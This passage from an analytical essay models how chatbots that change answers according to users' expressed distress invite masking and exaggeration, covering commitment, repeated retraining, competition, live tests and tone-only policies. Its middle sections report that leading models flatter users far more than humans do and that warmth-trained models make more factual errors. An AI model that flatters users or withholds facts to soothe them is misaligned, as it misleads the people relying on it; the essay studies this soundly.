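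This works because the fixed point is the best use of the messages, so a small step away from it does almost no harm but reduces gaming straight away. As β falls, the harm grows faster than the benefit, and below 0.59 any further reduction makes the replies worse. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best commitment is always above zero and below every positive fixed point. If η and γ are unrelated, the best commitment is almost equal to the fixed point when the stakes are tiny and about 79% of the fixed point when they are enormous.

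An improvement from 0.32 to 0.29 is small, but commitment can matter much more when the people who naturally express the least distress are the best at faking it. In Frankel and Kartik's most extreme case, the fixed point is hardly better than ignoring the data, while the best commitment is almost perfect.

Their advice depends on what the developer is trying to match. Suppose γ reflects how much a user wants a softer reply, and the developer wants to respond to that wish as well as to distress. When m is 1 and the wish gets more than about 38% of the weight, the result reverses, and the developer should respond more strongly than at the corresponding fixed point. A developer who also counts the effort users put into masking and exaggerating should respond less strongly.

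### The temptation to respond more

A developer who commits to β = 0.59 will soon see evidence against that choice. The new conversations fit a β of 0.74, so an analyst who studied them would correctly report that the chatbot was underusing users' emotional cues. If users kept writing as they do now, raising β to 0.74 would reduce the error from 0.29 to 0.26.

Users would stop writing that way once they noticed the change. After they adapted, the error would be 0.37, higher than at the start. The next analyst would recommend a β of about 0.65, and further rounds would bring the policy to the fixed point of 0.68, with an error of 0.32. Each analyst would have read the data correctly, but their combined changes would have eliminated the benefit of the commitment.

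Publishing the policy may help a developer keep to it, but outsiders can't easily check a promise to respond only slightly to emotional cues, because a slight tendency takes hundreds of replies to detect. They can more easily check a promise that distress never changes the facts in an answer, because comparing the replies to two messages, one with distress and one without, can reveal that a figure was left out.

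### Repeated retraining

A policy can drift without developers deliberately choosing a new one, because they retrain their models on recent data from people who have reacted to the previous version. Perdomo and colleagues named this problem *performative prediction* in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, defines it as a situation in which making a prediction can change reality. For example, if a navigation app recommends the fastest route to enough drivers, that route becomes congested and stops being the fastest. Performative prediction is broader than Goodhart's law, partly because it includes cases like this one, where nobody has tried to fool the system.

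Researchers call a model *performatively stable* if retraining leaves it unchanged, and *performatively optimal* if it has the smallest error once people have reacted to it. In the linear model, the fixed point is stable and the best commitment is optimal. Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining reaches a stable model under certain conditions, chiefly that people's behaviour doesn't change too much when the model does.

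The linear model shows what "too strongly" can mean. A developer who starts by ignoring distress and refits the policy each time users have adapted gets this sequence of β when m is 1:

0 → 1 → 0.50 → 0.80 → 0.61 → 0.73 → …

The policy overshoots in alternate directions, but by less each time, and it settles at 0.68. The same happens for any m below 2. When m is 3, the sequence is very different:

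0 → 1 → 0.10 → 0.92 → 0.12 → 0.89 → …

The strength of the chatbot's response to distress ends up swinging between about 0.87 and 0.13. After a round with a strong response, the messages contain so much acting that the refitted chatbot almost ignores distress. Users then stop acting, their messages become trustworthy, and the next refit restores the strong response. The error is 5.2 in the rounds with a strong response and 0.8 in the others. The average, 3.0, is three times the error from ignoring distress altogether.

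At m = 3, a fixed point exists at β = 0.40, with an error of 0.60, but a developer who keeps retraining never settles on it. The best commitment is a β of exactly 1/3, with an error of 0.56.

These errors are calculated as if the developer corrects immediately for the average exaggeration. A correction based on the previous round would be out of date. If gaming ability averages 2, replies in the strong rounds would then be almost 4 units too soft on average.

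Real retraining would probably make the policy swing less, because many users adapt slowly or never learn the rule and developers rarely discard all their old data. If the developer moves only halfway to the refitted value each time, a policy that starts at 0.87 goes to 0.50 and then to 0.40, close to the fixed point. But Björkegren and colleagues found similar problems in simulations, where periodically retraining a model could give poor results and converge slowly or not at all. They call secrecy combined with regular updates the "industry approach".

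Retraining can settle even when people react strongly to a model's predictions, according to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026). In Hardt's analysis, part of an outcome doesn't depend on the prediction. For instance, how long people watch a video depends partly on its quality and partly on how prominently the platform displays it, which depends on the predicted watch time. If a one-unit increase in the prediction raises the outcome by one unit or more, ordinary retraining never settles. Adding a large enough penalty for big predictions makes it settle on a scaled version of the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the prediction.

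Hardt's predictions change the outcome, whereas a distress-conditioned policy changes the display, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. A similar penalty does help in the linear model, however. If the developer penalises strong responses by an amount δ (delta), refitting gives

β = 1/(1 + δ + m²β²)

When m is 3 and δ is 1, repeated retraining settles at 1/3, which is also the best value to commit to. A developer could build this commitment into the training procedure and not have to defend it after every analysis. But the right penalty depends on the stakes, and a model would fit every new batch of data better without the penalty, so somebody still has to resist removing it.

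The developer may be able to learn the stakes from retraining. Hardt shows that two rounds are enough to measure the strength of the feedback in the simplest version of the watch-time model. In the linear model, a developer who takes distress at face value and finds a best-fitting β of 0.50 can infer that m is 1 and go straight to 0.59. This requires knowing that distress and gaming ability are unrelated, and how much each varies between users.

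A penalty also can't recover information that users' messages no longer contain. Hardt's result requires some part of the outcome to be independent of the model, and the linear model assumes that each user's natural expression still affects their messages even when they are acting. If users have other software rewrite their messages to get the answer they want, the messages may contain little information that retraining could use.

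### Competitors and live tests

A developer with competitors also finds it harder to commit to a weaker response. Frankel and Kartik interpret the fixed point as the likely outcome of a competitive market, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit data is at a disadvantage. An organisation can benefit from a weaker response only if its own policy affects how people behave.

Whether a chatbot developer is in that position depends on how users learn. If users learn how each chatbot reacts, a developer can reduce gaming by making its own chatbot respond less to emotional cues. If they pick up a general habit, such as sounding desperate with every chatbot, a small developer can't change it alone. Suppose all the other developers use a β of 0.68, users write accordingly, and m is 1. A small developer that uses 0.59 would then have an error of 0.33, compared with 0.32 if it copied the others.

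Competition can also reward sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, people who got interpersonal advice from a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to apologise and more convinced they were right. They still preferred the sycophantic models, even when the advice was bad.

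A chatbot that criticises distressed and calm users equally may therefore lose some of its distressed users to one that criticises them less. If a developer trains on users' ratings, the same preference can bring the leniency back even without a competitor. Competition encourages openness about survival figures, however, because a patient who wants to know her odds has a reason to leave a chatbot that withholds them for one that answers.

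Developers often test a new version of a chatbot by giving it to some users and comparing its results with the old version's. In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Hannah Li (2026) shows how such a test can favour the worse model. In an invented example, two models each succeed on 90% of routine writing tasks, but one succeeds on 70% of difficult tasks and the other on only 30%. The better model's first reply often impresses users, so they give it a harder task next. Over two turns, it succeeds 81% of the time, compared with 87% for the worse model.

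Distress could produce the same illusion. Suppose two chatbots each have 1,000 users, 240 of whom would naturally show distress, and each satisfies 90% of the people who write flatly. The first chatbot withholds figures from users who show distress, and 80 of the 240 have learned to write flatly. It satisfies 70% of the other 160. The second chatbot treats everyone's questions alike, so all 240 still show their distress, and it satisfies 75% of them. Overall, the first chatbot satisfies 86.8% of its users and the second 86.4%. The second chatbot is better but looks slightly worse because its users are still willing to show distress.

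To avoid this mistake, a developer can test both versions on the same messages, or report the mix of messages along with the success rate for each kind. Hannah Li proves that a live test will favor the same model as a test on identical messages if that model's advantage on identical messages is large enough compared with the change in what users send. Users who learned to hide their distress from one version may also keep hiding it from the next, so a short trial would miss much of the benefit of a policy that made hiding unnecessary. Li's analysis also assumes that users don't learn from one another, but forum posts about avoiding emotion show that they do.

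### Changing only the tone

A developer can lower the stakes, most obviously by keeping the content of the answer the same and letting distress change only the tone. If users care so little about tone that m is 0.25, retraining settles at a β of 0.95 with an error of about 0.05. The best commitment has a slightly lower β of 0.91, and its error also rounds to 0.05. At low stakes, the developer hardly needs commitment, because users gain little from faking distress.

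However, tone sometimes matters a lot to people. *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Message Framing in Communicating Prognosis to Parents* reports a randomised trial of videos about the prognosis of very premature babies. Of 220 participants, 196 preferred the optimistic framing. If a chatbot reserved hopeful wording for people who sounded distressed, almost everyone would have a reason to sound that way. But it can instead use hopeful wording with anyone who prefers it.

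The trial also weakens the case for using distress to decide who gets an optimistic answer. Participants' anxiety rose by about 6 points after the first video, whichever framing it used. Those who chose the optimistic video also tended to prefer optimism in general, which suggests a lasting preference that a chatbot could ask about. The 89% figure may not apply to the patient, because watching a video about a baby is different from typing a question about one's own cancer.

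A change of tone can alter what a patient understands. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care*, a systematic review, describes a study in which patients were generally more optimistic than their doctors. Patients were more likely to agree with their oncologist's estimate of the chance of cure if the oncologist had made at least one pessimistic statement, while optimistic statements made no difference. A chatbot that gave frightened patients the right percentage but left out every discouraging sentence could therefore leave them with a different idea of their chances. If a policy keeps the content the same whatever the user's tone, that content has to include a plain statement of what a bad figure means.

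Language models may also fail to separate tone from content. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to sound warmer also made more factual errors. Their replies were shorter too, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but length explained little of the difference in accuracy.

An instruction about tone can have large effects on content. When Shi and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to be warm in every reply, its accuracy on written medical questions fell from 43% to 22%, while its score on mathematics problems rose from 39% to 65%. They dispute that warmth is the root cause, but a developer still can't assume that a policy changes only tone just because its instructions mention only tone.

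Tone can instead depend on the subject of the question. Shi and colleagues trained three small models to be direct about mathematics, firm when users sought agreement, professional about medicine and warm when giving emotional support. On the test of self-contradiction under pressure, these models scored 42%, 51% and 62%, while versions trained to be warm about everything scored 27%, 22% and 55%. A user gains little by sounding upset under such a policy, because the topic determines the tone. But a terrified patient who asks about her prognosis gets a professional tone rather than a warm one.

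Some ways of presenting bad news may suit frightened and calm patients alike. In another study in the same systematic review, patients compared a single median survival time with a description of the worst, typical and best cases. More of them thought the three cases would help them understand and plan, and would be more reassuring and less upsetting, but the study didn't measure whether this was true. If they were right, a chatbot could use this format for everyone and would have less need to know who was frightened.

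### What each policy costs distressed users

In the linear model, letting distress affect the content slightly works better than letting it affect the content strongly or not at all. But replies in that model vary by degrees, while a survival figure is either included or left out. To respond only weakly to distress, a chatbot would have to leave the figure out for distressed users only some of the time.

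Suppose that, of the 160 distressed users who naturally show the cue, 80 want the figure and 80 would rather not see it. Each of the 80 who want it would put in up to 4 units of effort to get it. Hiding their distress takes between 0 and 8 units, spread evenly across those 80 users.

| Panicked messages answered without the figure | Users who mask | Users who want the figure but miss it | Users who get a figure they didn't want |
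|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| One in five | 8 | 14 | 64 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 80 |

The weak policy greatly reduces masking, but it is never the best of the three. If missing a wanted figure is more than twice as bad as seeing an unwanted one, the chatbot should never withhold the figure. If missing it is less than twice as bad, always withholding the figure does the least harm, ignoring the effort of masking. Either way, asking patients what they want to know works better, because both groups can then get the answer they prefer.

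For answers that do vary by degrees, the main alternatives compare as follows:

| What distress changes | Reason to mask | Reason to exaggerate | Cost to distressed users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | None | No extra gentleness, and nobody notices how they feel |
| Only the tone | Small, unless users suspect that the facts change too | Small, if anyone can ask for a gentler tone | Factual errors, or bad news that is easier to overlook |
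| The content, slightly | Moderate | Moderate | Missing facts or criticism, and the effort of managing how they sound |

Ignoring distress is the hardest policy to game, and it treats people who show little emotion the same as everyone else. But it is also the harshest towards people who can't say what they need. For example, a suicidal user who asks a factual question in obvious despair would get only the facts.

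A tone-only policy treats that user better, provided the developer checks that the facts stay the same. Even then, a patient who gets a gentle reply can't see the reply she would have got by writing calmly. If she suspects that the calm reply would have contained more information, she will mask her fear next time, even though she has nothing to gain, and accuracy tests won't reveal this problem. The developer can reduce her suspicion by publishing the results of paired tests and by having the chatbot give the figure before offering comfort.

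For users in danger, the chatbot can answer the question in full and then ask how they are. This leaves them little reason to hide their distress, although some will hide it anyway to avoid being asked. When a full answer would be dangerous, as with a question about lethal doses, the chatbot can't answer in full, and people who know that distress changes its answers will still have a reason to sound calm.
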